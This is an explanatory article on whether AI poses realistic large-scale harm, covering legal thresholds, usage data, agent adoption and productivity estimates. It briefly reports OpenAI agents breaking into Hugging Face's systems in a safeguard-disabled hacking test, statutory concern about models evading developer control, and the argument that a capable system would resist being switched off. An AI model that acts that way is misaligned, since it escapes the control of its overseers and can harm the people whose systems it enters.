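# Are AI tools a realistic cause of large-scale harm, or mainly a commercial product with limited uses?

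## What counts as large-scale harm, and what is in dispute?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems for tasks such as understanding language, recognising images and making plans. Most people know it through chatbots such as ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. Chatbots answer questions, draft text and write computer code, and companies sell them by subscription, like other software. Some of the researchers and executives behind these products also warn that the same technology could escape human control, or help somebody make a biological weapon or shut down a hospital's computers. Other specialists think these warnings are fanciful, or a distraction from damage that AI already does. The dispute is partly about facts and partly the result of imprecise language, since people who argue about whether AI is "dangerous" often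 have different systems and very different amounts of harm in mind.

### Models, products, agents and safeguards

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its developer runs an enormous body of writing through it and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts the next word or fragment of a word well. The model answers a question by repeatedly predicting what comes next and adding it to the answer. Further training, in which people or other programs grade the answers, makes the model follow instructions. This process does not guarantee that answers are checked against the facts, so a model can produce a fluent, confident statement that is false, which engineers call a hallucination. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time.

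A product is what the customer uses, such as ChatGPT, and a model is the underlying system that the product runs on. One model can underlie a chatbot, a programming tool and a clinic's note-taking software, and the firm that sells a product often did not train its model. This distinction matters legally because New York's rules for frontier models apply to developers. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains that a business does not automatically come under those rules by buying an ordinary AI application.

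An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Software gives the model a goal, the model writes a command, the software runs it and returns the result, and the cycle repeats. An agent repairing a faulty program can search the code, change it, run the tests and try again without needing approval for each step. This makes agents attractive, but it also means that mistakes can compound before a person steps in, a problem Business Today describes in its account of an MIT Technology Review analysis.

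Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from doing or assisting harm. They include training the model to refuse certain requests, screening questions and answers, monitoring accounts, and restricting who gets access. A developer can switch many of them off. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two writers in Breakthrough Journal, a magazine on technology and the environment, point out that OpenAI had disabled the standard safeguards of its commercial products for that test. The episode is therefore much stronger evidence of what the models can do than of what an ordinary subscriber's chatbot will do.

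### A scale of harm

A workable definition of large-scale harm is hundreds of deaths or more, or losses of a billion dollars or more. Harm to one person, such as a patient who takes the wrong dose of a medicine on a chatbot's advice, is at the bottom of the scale.

One is diffuse harm, which consists of small injuries to many people with no single event. If a chatbot's health advice were slightly worse than what people would otherwise have found, and one user in a million died each year because of the difference, 500 million users would mean 500 deaths a year. No single death would look like a disaster, and investigators would struggle to tell these deaths from the ones that would have happened anyway.

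The other is catastrophe, a single event or closely linked chain of events that causes large-scale harm. Human extinction is the extreme case, far above the threshold. The Breakthrough Journal writers illustrate the gap with a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, of whether AI could cause extinction. RAND's researchers ruled out nuclear war as a means of extinction because the world has too few usable warheads to kill everyone, but such a war could still kill hundreds of millions of people, perhaps billions. An argument that AI cannot exterminate humanity therefore does not rule out smaller catastrophes, which make up nearly the whole range.

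### Where the law draws the line

Two American states have written numbers into law. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is the older. The text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident, and the model must have done one of these things:

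- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally set the threshold for "critical harms" at 100 or more people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A 2026 amendment replaced that definition with California's, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The current wording, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), sets the thresholds at more than fifty people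 and more than one billion dollars, and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Because the lower casualty threshold came from California's text, it suggests a wish for uniform rules more than new evidence about the danger.

The statutory test is looser than the broader idea of large-scale harm in one respect and tighter in several others. Fifty-one serious injuries are enough, even if nobody dies. But the harm must come from a "single incident", so diffuse harm, such as the 500 deaths a year in the health-advice example, would not count. Only damage to property counts towards the billion dollars, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* excludes a fall in share prices in a separate clause. Both states also exclude the lawful activity of the federal government, which probably removes much military use. And both exclude information that was already publicly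 accessible in substantially similar form from another source. That exclusion is a legal version of the question of uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with AI than with other available means, such as a search engine.

Developers must also report much smaller harms. In both states, a loss of control over a frontier model that injures one person is a "critical safety incident". Developers must report such incidents within 15 days under California's law, in force since January 2026, and within 72 hours under New York's, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois has passed a similar law that also requires independent audits. All three states rely on disclosure. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

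None of this shows that a catastrophe is likely. California's legislators recorded a "concern" that advanced systems "could have capabilities" for hacking, biological attack or loss of control, and they set a threshold for developers to watch. That threshold may change. SB 53 already requires a yearly review of which models and developers it covers, but not of the figures of 50 people and $1 billion. In November 2026, the state announced next steps on mandatory safety standards in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

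### Three claims that people run together

A common sceptical argument consists of three claims that each need their own evidence: that most people use AI for emails, homework and code, that the danger is therefore limited, and that warnings of disaster are therefore exaggerated.

The weakest step in the argument is the inference from mundane use to limited danger. Figures on use describe typical cases, but danger depends on the worst cases and how serious their consequences are. A dull task can inform a momentous decision. Branko Marcetic gives an example in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026), drawing on a CNN report. In the spring of 2026, an analyst at a US special operations command used a chatbot to help write a report on the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot's text falsely stated that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear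 weapons programme. American forces prepared to board the ship, and aircraft had already taken off when officials checked the report, found the error and called off the operation.

Summarising information for a report is an ordinary use of AI, yet here it could have led to an armed clash between two nuclear powers. Nobody was attacking anything, and the model was not escaping anyone's control. The remark that AI "almost started a war" comes from an unnamed CNN source, however, and human checks did catch the mistake, which supports those who trust institutions. The case shows that a mundane use can be very dangerous, but not how often that happens. On a plain reading, the state laws also have a gap, because none of the kinds of conduct that California and New York list would cover a war that began with a false sentence in a chatbot's report.

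A person can think the warnings are exaggerated without believing that the danger is small. The Breakthrough Journal writers distrust predictions of doom and see little evidence that agents act of their own volition, but they also hold that software "need not be autonomous, much less self aware, to do terrible damage". Some warnings can also be exaggerated when others are not. According to Business Today, one contributor to the MIT Technology Review analysis saw no realistic way for AI with present capabilities to kill everyone. Another was more cautious, because some developments that people once dismissed as speculation have since become plausible. Business Today nonetheless treats deaths from AI-assisted cyberattacks, biological threats and warfare as credible.

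### Four positions

Some critics argue that generative AI is a product with limited uses that its makers have oversold. They consider it useful for some drafting and coding, unreliable for much else, and too expensive for what it does. The technology writer Ed Zitron, a prominent critic of this kind, expects financial trouble when investors stop paying for the boom.

**A normal technology.** In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a normal technology. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word does not mean trivial. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because adoption is slower than invention, and they expect people and organisations to stay in control of it. They recommend dealing with catastrophic risks through resilience,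 a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, and they oppose drastic measures aimed at a hypothetical superintelligence.

**Present harms as the real problem.** Marcetic argues that the debate over extinction is largely beside the point because AI is already doing immense damage in war, education and elsewhere. He blames institutions' rush to put error-prone software into every part of life. He argues that fixation on rogue agents or superintelligence hides this present damage, though he does not say people should ignore those risks.

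Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, and Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, both think AI could cause a catastrophe, even extinction. A central worry is that a sufficiently capable system with a badly specified goal would have reason to resist being switched off, because it could not reach the goal while off. In 2023 both men signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

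All four camps can accept that most use of AI is mundane. They part company over what follows.

| Position | Is the danger limited? | Are warnings of disaster exaggerated? |
|---|---|---|
| Limited product (Zitron) | Largely, apart from the financial risk | Yes |
| Normal technology (Narayanan and Kapoor) | No, but it resembles the dangers of earlier technologies | Yes, where they assume an uncontrollable superintelligence |
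| Present harms (Marcetic) | No, and much of the damage has already happened | Largely beside the point |
| Live catastrophe (Bengio, Russell) | No | No |

Some of these disagreements can be tested against evidence. Zitron's view depends on what the models can do and what customers will pay for, and researchers can measure both. Narayanan and Kapoor differ from Bengio and Russell in their predictions about whether people will keep control of systems far more capable than today's. Narayanan and Kapoor present theirs as the median outcome, without giving probabilities, so even they allow for something worse.

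Marcetic and Bengio could both be right about the facts, with AI doing serious damage now and a catastrophe possible later, and still disagree about which deserves attention first. The answer depends partly on expected loss, the probability of an event multiplied by the loss it would cause. A one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a million deaths has the same expected toll as a certain thousand deaths a year. But there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate such a probability, and many of the people who offer estimates work for the companies that sell AI.

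## What are AI systems used for today?

The companies that sell AI hold the best evidence on what people do with it. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, store their customers' conversations, and both now publish counts of what those conversations are about. People are bad at remembering and describing their own habits, so these counts are clearly better than surveys for describing ordinary use, though they are much less useful for assessing danger.

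### Advice, information and writing

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of ChatGPT. It uses one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations sampled from the consumer plans between May 2024 and June 2025. The researchers, from OpenAI, Duke and Harvard, did not read the messages. A program removed names and other identifying details, and a language model then sorted each message into one of 24 categories, using up to ten earlier messages for context. The researchers grouped these categories into seven topics. To test the method, they compared the model's labels with human labels on a public collection of chatbot conversations.

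By mid-2025, about 29% of messages were for practical guidance, meaning advice fitted to the person, such as tutoring or a runner's training plan. Requests for information, where the right answer is the same for everybody, had grown from 14% to 24% in a year. Writing had fallen from 36% to 24%, and about two-thirds of it was editing, translating or summarising text the user supplied. Computer programming made up only 4.2%.

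The share of messages unrelated to paid work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025. Work messages more than tripled over the same period, from 213 million to 716 million a day, but personal messages grew faster, rising eightfold to 1.9 billion. Most of the shift came from existing users changing their habits rather than from new users with different ones.

OpenAI now updates these figures under the name Signals, using a million messages a month from adults on consumer plans. For September 2026, Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* gives 28.1% for practical guidance, 21.4% for writing and 20.2% for information, with 32.2% of all messages related to work. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) puts coding help at 4.6%. The lower information share in Signals than in the 2025 paper doesn't show that people now look up less information, because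 the two series disagree even where they overlap. Signals puts information at 18.3% in June 2025, far below the paper's 24%. Within Signals, the share has risen since July 2024, when it was 16.7%.

Use of AI at work is also becoming more varied. OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) sorts work messages into 165 activities, such as preparing teaching materials or analysing business data. Search Engine Journal reports that, in the average country, the ten most common activities' share of work messages fell from 56.0% in early 2025 to 51.1% in the third quarter of 2026.

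### Claude and the measurement of autonomy

In its Economic Index report of June 2026, Anthropic classified conversations by what they produced. The figures cover Claude's ordinary chat and Cowork, a product that carries out office tasks. Explanations were the most common output, at 17% of conversations, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%. Code and other technical work made up about a sixth. Personal use accounted for around 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends, when emotional support, medical questions and investment advice became more common and business letters and slide decks less common.

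What people appear to use AI for depends a good deal on which product's users are counted. In February 2026, coding made up 35% of use on the Claude website, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*, which also put work at 45%, personal use at 42% and coursework at 12%. The coding figure is not strictly comparable with ChatGPT's 4% because the classifiers differ. But Chatterji and colleagues found a similar gap in earlier data and attributed it partly to the kinds of people who use each product.

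The June report also estimates how much people leave for Claude to decide. A classifier rates each conversation from 1 (no autonomy) to 5 (extreme autonomy). Translating a document scores low because the text largely determines the answer, while building a website scores high because it involves many choices that the user never specified. Conversations in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, scored 0.37 points higher on average than those in chat and Cowork.

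About two-thirds of that difference arose because people delegated more of the same kind of task, and the rest came from a different mix of tasks. Claude Code runs more often on Anthropic's strongest models, which might partly explain the difference. But a gap of 0.26 points remained among conversations that used the same mid-range model, Sonnet, so the design of the product seems to matter more than the model it runs on.

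A figure of 0.37 points on such a scale is hard to interpret. The scores are also Claude's own judgements, since Anthropic (2026) says it produces measures of this type by asking Claude questions about anonymised transcripts. The June report includes a comparison that is easier to interpret. People who wrote a blog post in chat or Cowork typically took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the typical Claude Code session that produced a blog post contained a single human instruction.

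### From conversations to delegated tasks

The growth of agents matters more for safety than the shift from writing to advice, because an agent's command takes effect when it runs, while a chat answer has no effect until somebody acts on it.

The most detailed figures are for Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and office work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Codex's weekly users increased more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026. The paper compares individual customers, business customers and OpenAI's own staff. One of its measures is output tokens, which are the pieces of text a model generates, often a word or part of a word.

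| Measure, June 2026 | Individual customers | Business customers | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used Codex in the past 28 days | Under 1% | 17.3% | Almost all |
| Codex's share of output tokens from Codex and ChatGPT | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who never ran two tasks at once during one week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |

The first two rows give very different impressions of the same customers. Agents generate far more text than chatbots because they work through many steps, so a few heavy users can dominate a token count. Among engineers at business customers, Codex produced 88.3% of all tokens, but its share for the average engineer was only 26.8%. Diario TI's *OpenAI detecta una brecha creciente en el uso empresarial* notes that a similar OpenAI figure for large companies, a 64% share of tokens, does not mean 64% of users or tasks, and that a long output can be worthless.

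The tasks are also getting longer. In December 2025, 2.1% of individual Codex users made at least one request in the month that would have taken an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026, the share was 25.6%. In Johnston and colleagues' study, a model estimated these durations from the text of the requests, so the figures show what people asked for, not whether Codex completed it. Fewer than 1% of individual customers used Codex at all, so the 25.6% corresponds to fewer than three in every thousand individual customers.

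OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* reports that between April and November 2026, the average business user's weekly requests to its frontier models rose 3.5-fold, while requests to all models rose 1.4-fold. Scientists also delegate work to AI. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that in a study of about 207,000 research sessions, data analysis accounted for 33.7% of sessions in Claude and 48.1% in Claude Code.

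Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) describes what companies do with AI output, which usage records cannot show. It draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, including law practices, hedge funds, dental groups and a trucking firm. The interviewers recorded nearly 300 uses, according to Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds*. One dental office had an agent answer night calls that would otherwise have gone to voicemail. Of 100 internal tools that interviewees had built with AI and described in detail, 80 automated work that people had done by hand, and 20 replaced software the company used to buy. The most valuable uses nearly always required a company to change its processes or its staff's roles.

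These companies are all paying customers, so the interviews leave out any firm that tried Claude and stopped using it. The interviews show what AI can do in a business that has made it work, but a broader survey would be needed to measure how often businesses succeed.

### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau surveys a large sample of American businesses every two weeks for its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Until November 2025, it asked whether a business had used AI in producing goods or services, and about 10% said yes that autumn. The Bureau then broadened the question to cover AI use in any business function, and about 18% said yes.

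Most of that jump reflects the new wording. A bakery that used a chatbot to write advertisements or sort invoices, but not to make its bread, could truthfully answer no to the old question and yes to the new one. A chart that joins the two series will show adoption nearly doubling within weeks, even though many of those businesses were already using AI. Only figures from the same question are comparable. Under the new question, the share rose steadily from 18% to 22% in eight months, which still leaves out nearly four in five firms.

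The headline figure also counts all firms equally, whether they have three employees or thirty thousand, and whether they used AI once in the two weeks or depend on it. It understates how many people work for a business that uses AI, and it does not measure how heavily firms rely on it.

### What the usage records leave out

Some of the gaps come from how the researchers drew their samples. Chatterji and colleagues excluded business, enterprise and education plans, people who used ChatGPT without logging in, and users who gave their age as under 18. They also excluded deleted conversations, accounts that OpenAI had banned, and users who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages. Privacy justifies most of these exclusions, but a person planning a crime has good reason to opt out or delete the conversation, and OpenAI bans some of the people it catches. The study therefore probably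 undercounts the users who matter most to an assessment of misuse.

Signals likewise omits Codex and the enterprise plans. Anthropic's index includes software that connects to Claude through Anthropic's own service, but not customers who use Claude through another company's cloud.

Several of the settings in which a mistake could do most damage are largely or wholly missing:

- **Military and intelligence work.** NATO announced in April 2025 that it had bought the Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir for its operational command. The system uses language models and other AI to combine intelligence, support targeting and help commanders plan operations.
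- **Government decisions.** In January 2026 the US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which run public health insurance for older Americans, began a trial in six states. Contractors use AI to help judge whether certain treatments qualify for payment, though a clinician must make any decision to refuse.
- **Hospitals.** Kaiser Permanente, a large American health care group, announced in August 2024 that it would offer its doctors software from the company Abridge at 40 hospitals and more than 600 medical offices. The software listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor then checks.
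- **Banks and infrastructure.** Banks use machine learning to screen payments for fraud and to score loan applicants, and electricity companies use it to forecast demand. Much of this software is older than ChatGPT and involves no conversation that anybody could sample.
- **Open-weight models.** Some developers publish a model's weights, so that anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it. The developer then has no record of what people ask, and cannot ban a user or stop someone from removing the safeguards.
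- **The AI laboratories themselves.** At Anthropic, agents worked six hours for every hour worked by an employee by August 2026, according to Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. OpenAI's research division drew on 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day worked by a researcher, as reported in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*.

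These examples show that organisations use AI in consequential work, but not that the systems perform badly there. In at least the Medicare and Kaiser arrangements, a person checks the software's output before the final decision. No public usage study measures how carefully that person checks.

The laboratories are a special case because they employ few people but use AI to build the next generation of AI. Johnston and colleagues' study describes OpenAI's staff, which begins to fill the gap in information about the laboratories. The agents still need a good deal of help. On jobs that would take a person four to eight hours, a human had to step in more than half the time, according to The Free Press Journal.

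Outsiders have few ways to check any of this. The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots to Codex* points out that every figure in the Codex study comes from OpenAI, which sells Codex. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a handful of laboratories hold most of the data, and that the public collections open to other researchers lean towards casual use. In a pilot, Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies of Claude and analyse the results, but Anthropic staff collected the data.

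### One message in a million

Suppose the records were complete. A table of common uses would still weight each message equally, however unequal the consequences.

Users sent about 2.6 billion messages a day on ChatGPT's consumer plans in June 2025. A use that makes up one message in a million would account for 2,600 messages a day, or roughly 950,000 a year. A sample of 1.1 million messages would include about one of them on average, with a one-in-three chance of including none.

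Even that one message would be hard to recognise. The 24 categories describe the kind of help a person wants, so a question about growing a dangerous virus could be filed under "specific info", along with a question about the qualifying time for the Boston Marathon. Adding a category for dangerous requests would not solve the problem, because a classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless message in a thousand would produce about 1,100 false alarms for the single true case.

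A tiny share of AI use could account for most of the expected harm, as the following example shows. Its figures are invented, apart from the rough total of a trillion messages a year. If an ordinary message does a hundredth of a cent of damage on average, through bad advice or a faulty spreadsheet, a trillion of them do $100 million of damage a year. Suppose also that one message in a million belongs to a dangerous use, and that each of these million messages has one chance in ten million of contributing to a disaster that costs $10 billion. That makes one disaster every ten years on average, and an expected loss of $1 billion a year. Dangerous uses would then make up one-millionth of the traffic but about 91% of the expected loss. In roughly nine years out of ten no disaster would occur, and an observer who looked only at damage already done would see only the $100 million.

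The result depends heavily on how likely a dangerous request is to end in disaster. If each dangerous message has one chance in a billion of contributing to the disaster, the expected loss from that use falls to $10 million a year, and ordinary use accounts for 91% of the total instead, even though the share of dangerous messages is the same. That likelihood depends on how much uplift the model provides, how well its safeguards work and what other obstacles stand in the way, none of which can be learned from a count of topics. So the usage studies cannot establish that the danger is limited by showing that most use is mundane. They cannot support the opposite conclusion either, since most rare uses of anything are harmless.

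A dangerous message can look ordinary. A classifier would probably have put the military analyst's report on the Chinese ship in the same category as business memos.

Frequency of use is a better guide to diffuse harm, and even a small percentage of messages can be a large number. About 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned relationships and personal reflection, which Chatterji and colleagues describe as a fairly small share. At June 2025 volume, that is about 50 million messages a day.

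## How much has AI added to economic output?

Message counts measure how often people use AI, but not how much they gain from it. To measure the gain, economists have to trace the time a worker saves through to the national accounts, and part of the saving is lost at each stage.

### From a faster task to a richer economy

Suppose a copywriter spends 40% of her week drafting text, and a chatbot halves the time this takes. The chatbot's maker could truthfully advertise a 50% saving, but she has saved only 20% of her week, or 15% if she spends a quarter of the saved time checking the drafts for mistakes.

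Whether the agency finishes more work depends on her colleagues. If an art director must review every advertisement and has no spare hours, the extra drafts wait for his approval. Even if the agency finishes more advertisements, it still needs clients who want them. It may have to cut its prices, or it may win business from a rival whose sales fall by the same amount, which adds nothing to national output.

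Labour productivity is output divided by the labour used to produce it. If the copywriter produces the same work in fewer hours, her productivity rises but total output does not. Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of all the final goods and services a country produces, rises only when somebody uses the freed hours to produce something else that people buy. The effect on GDP also depends on the size of the industry. A 10% gain in an industry that makes up 1% of the economy raises GDP by about 0.1%.

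AI can also raise GDP simply because firms spend money on it. *AI and the Economy* (2026) treats AI partly as a form of capital, like machinery, and more capital means more output. Separately, AI can raise total factor productivity, the amount an economy produces from given quantities of labour and capital, by improving decisions or reducing waste. Spending on a data centre counts towards GDP even if the finished centre achieves little, so total factor productivity is the better test of whether the technology is useful.

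### More code than software

The losses are easiest to observe in software, because each stage of development leaves a record. Developers save their changes as "commits", bundle them into "pull requests" for colleagues to review, and then publish a release that people can install.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week a year earlier, because someone from the same period who appeared not to use AI might have been using it privately. Developers who adopted everything from autocomplete to autonomous agents made 180% more commits, but worked on only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases.

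Demirer and colleagues favour the explanation that people still have to review, combine and launch what the software writes. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between AI output and the human work that follows it. An elasticity of zero would mean the two combine in fixed proportions, like car bodies and engines, while a high one would mean more of either could easily make up for less of the other.

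A simple version of their model shows how tightly 0.25 limits output. Let C be the amount of code and R the amount of human review, weighted equally here to simplify the calculation. Finished output is then (½C⁻³ + ½R⁻³)^(−1/3). If review stays the same, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and increasing it without limit raises output by only 26%.

Demirer and colleagues found that more new applications appeared across four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, from mid-2025, but that total use of new applications in their first three months did not increase. A growing share failed to reach even a modest audience. The data cannot show whether the extra applications are poor or customers take time to find them. The study also leaves out software that companies build for internal use, which is a serious gap because businesses account for much of the AI industry's sales.

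*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines private code at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told its engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI, and chose merged pull requests as the measure. The study analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

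Some of that increase would have happened anyway. When He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adoption, and adjusted for company-wide changes each month, their main estimate fell to 1.46 times. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted, gave average effects of roughly 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think those methods understate a gain that grows with experience. The developers chose when to start, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

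The engineers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the increase. But the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the company coped mainly by automating review. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, which is somewhat reassuring, but that measure misses faults nobody has noticed yet.

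At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on the main coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. The company set no limits on this spending and was unusually keen on AI, so the researchers treat their results as an upper bound for the industry. Even there, the gain in code output was 44% in code collections begun since 2022 and a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. The researchers did not measure the value of the extra code.

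A larger, earlier dataset supports the same conclusion. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States and that this raised quarterly code contributions by 3.6%. These figures mostly reflect older tools, so they are a poor guide to what agents do now.

### From output to earnings

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people that the consultancy McKinsey ran in May and June 2026. Eighty percent said AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37% said it had contributed positively to their organisation's earnings before interest and tax, about the same share as a year earlier. About 6% credited AI with at least 5% of those earnings and called its impact significant.

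Over the same year, the share of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue who reported scaling agents rose from 27% to 40%. The 40% and the 37% together do not show that nearly all firms that scale agents make money from them, because the 37% covers respondents from organisations of every size, and the people in the two groups may be different.

The flat 37% is weaker evidence of failure than it looks. If a firm's rivals also use AI, it may have to pass its savings on to customers through lower prices, leaving its earnings unchanged. The survey also records what people believe about their employers, and a middle manager may not know the facts. On the other hand, 32% said their organisations had decided against buying at least one piece of software because they could build it with AI. Part of the buyer's saving is a lost sale for the supplier, so the economy gains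 less than the buyer saves.

### Acemoglu's formula

How much should all this add up to? The most influential cautious estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics and first circulated the paper that year, before agents were in wide use. He relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, which gives a rule for small improvements:

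productivity gain ≈ share of GDP from the affected tasks × average cost saving on those tasks

Acemoglu took his inputs from earlier research. About 19.9% of the economy's tasks are exposed to AI, and firms could profitably automate about 23% of those within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of tasks. He assumed AI would save 27% of labour costs on these tasks, an average from early studies of call-centre work and writing. Labour makes up about 57% of the cost, so the saving on total cost is 27% × 57%, or 15.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 15.4% gives a productivity gain of about 0.7% over the whole ten years.

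Acemoglu then lowered the figure to around 0.5%, because the early studies covered work that is relatively easy for AI. "I don't think we should belittle 0.5 percent in 10 years," he said in MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, but he called it disappointing compared with what the industry had promised. GDP would grow somewhat more than productivity, because firms would also invest.

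More capable models should increase the inputs to this calculation. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) uses experiments with consultants, data analysts and managers to project that AI will raise productivity on affected tasks by 175.1%. It drops the 23% filter and multiplies 19.9% by 175.1% by 57% to get a gain of about 20% over ten years.

That calculation treats a 175% increase in output per hour as a 175% cost saving, but a saving can't exceed 100%. A worker who produces 175% more per hour needs about 36% of the former time for each job, so the saving is 64%. Correcting this lowers the estimate from 20% to 7.3%, and restoring Acemoglu's 23% filter lowers it to 1.7%.

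| Case | Exposed tasks | Share profitable to automate | Labour cost saving | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 19.9% | 23% | 27% | 0.7% |
| Larger saving only | 19.9% | 23% | 64% | 1.7% |
| All exposed tasks profitable | 19.9% | 100% | 27% | 3.1% |
| Both changes | 19.9% | 100% | 64% | 7.3% |
| An illustrative case for 2026 | 40% | 50% | 32% | 3.6% |

The last row assumes that agents have doubled the range of exposed tasks and that half of these are worth automating. Both numbers are guesses. The row's 32% saving follows from He and colleagues' main estimate, since a developer who produces 1.46 times as many pull requests in the same hours spends about 32% less time on each.

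The number of tasks that AI affects matters more than how much it saves on each. Even if AI did the affected tasks for nothing, the saving would rise only from 27% to 100%, and the gain would be 2.6% with Acemoglu's other inputs unchanged. The affected share of tasks could in principle rise from 4.6% to several times that, but it is also his least certain input. The 23% used to calculate it comes from a study of computer vision (software that interprets images), and there is no strong reason to expect the same figure for language models that work through a web browser. How quickly firms approach the right figure is a separate question about adoption.

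The software evidence supports Acemoglu's other input, an assumed saving of 27%. If hours stayed the same, 30% more releases implies a time saving of 23% per release, slightly below his figure, while 180% more commits implies a saving of 64% per commit. A forecaster who measures the saving in code written instead of finished software will get a much larger estimate of AI's effect on the economy.

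The formula covers little besides cheaper versions of existing work, which gives optimists a better objection than the size of the inputs. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that Acemoglu left out the most important channels, above all research. If AI helps scientists and engineers discover more, productivity grows faster every year instead of rising only once. The essay suggests that more computing-intensive research could double the rate of productivity growth. Doubling a rate of 1.5% a year would leave productivity about 16% higher after ten years than without the change, far beyond anything in the table.

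Bottlenecks could hold back research too. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews work by the economist Charles Jones, who argues that the steps of research that are hard to improve will limit the effect of speeding up the rest. A laboratory that can generate a thousand promising molecules a day may still need several years to test them in patients. So far the best measurements of such bottlenecks come from software, where they have been severe, but drug development may differ. Acemoglu's estimate is a reasonable account of cost savings from the AI of 2024, but not an upper limit on what AI could eventually do.

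### What customers pay

Company revenue is the most concrete evidence that buyers find AI useful. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). An S-1 is the document a company files with the American securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. These filings contain audited annual accounts, so they are more reliable than earlier press estimates, although half-year figures are usually unaudited.

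Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* puts Anthropic's revenue at $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was more than three times the 2025 total. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that growth slowed in the third quarter. Outsiders cannot yet check OpenAI's revenue in the same way because it has published no comparable filing. Parekh (2026) writes in *AI* that observers now expect OpenAI's share offering next year.

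A non-cash charge made up $72.4 billion of Anthropic's $80.7 billion net loss for the half-year, so the net loss does not prove that the business is failing. The company had raised money through instruments that convert into shares, and it had to record a larger liability for them as its valuation rose. Its loss from operations was $693 million, or about 4% of revenue, down from 184% a year earlier. In the second quarter it made an operating profit of $974 million, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026).

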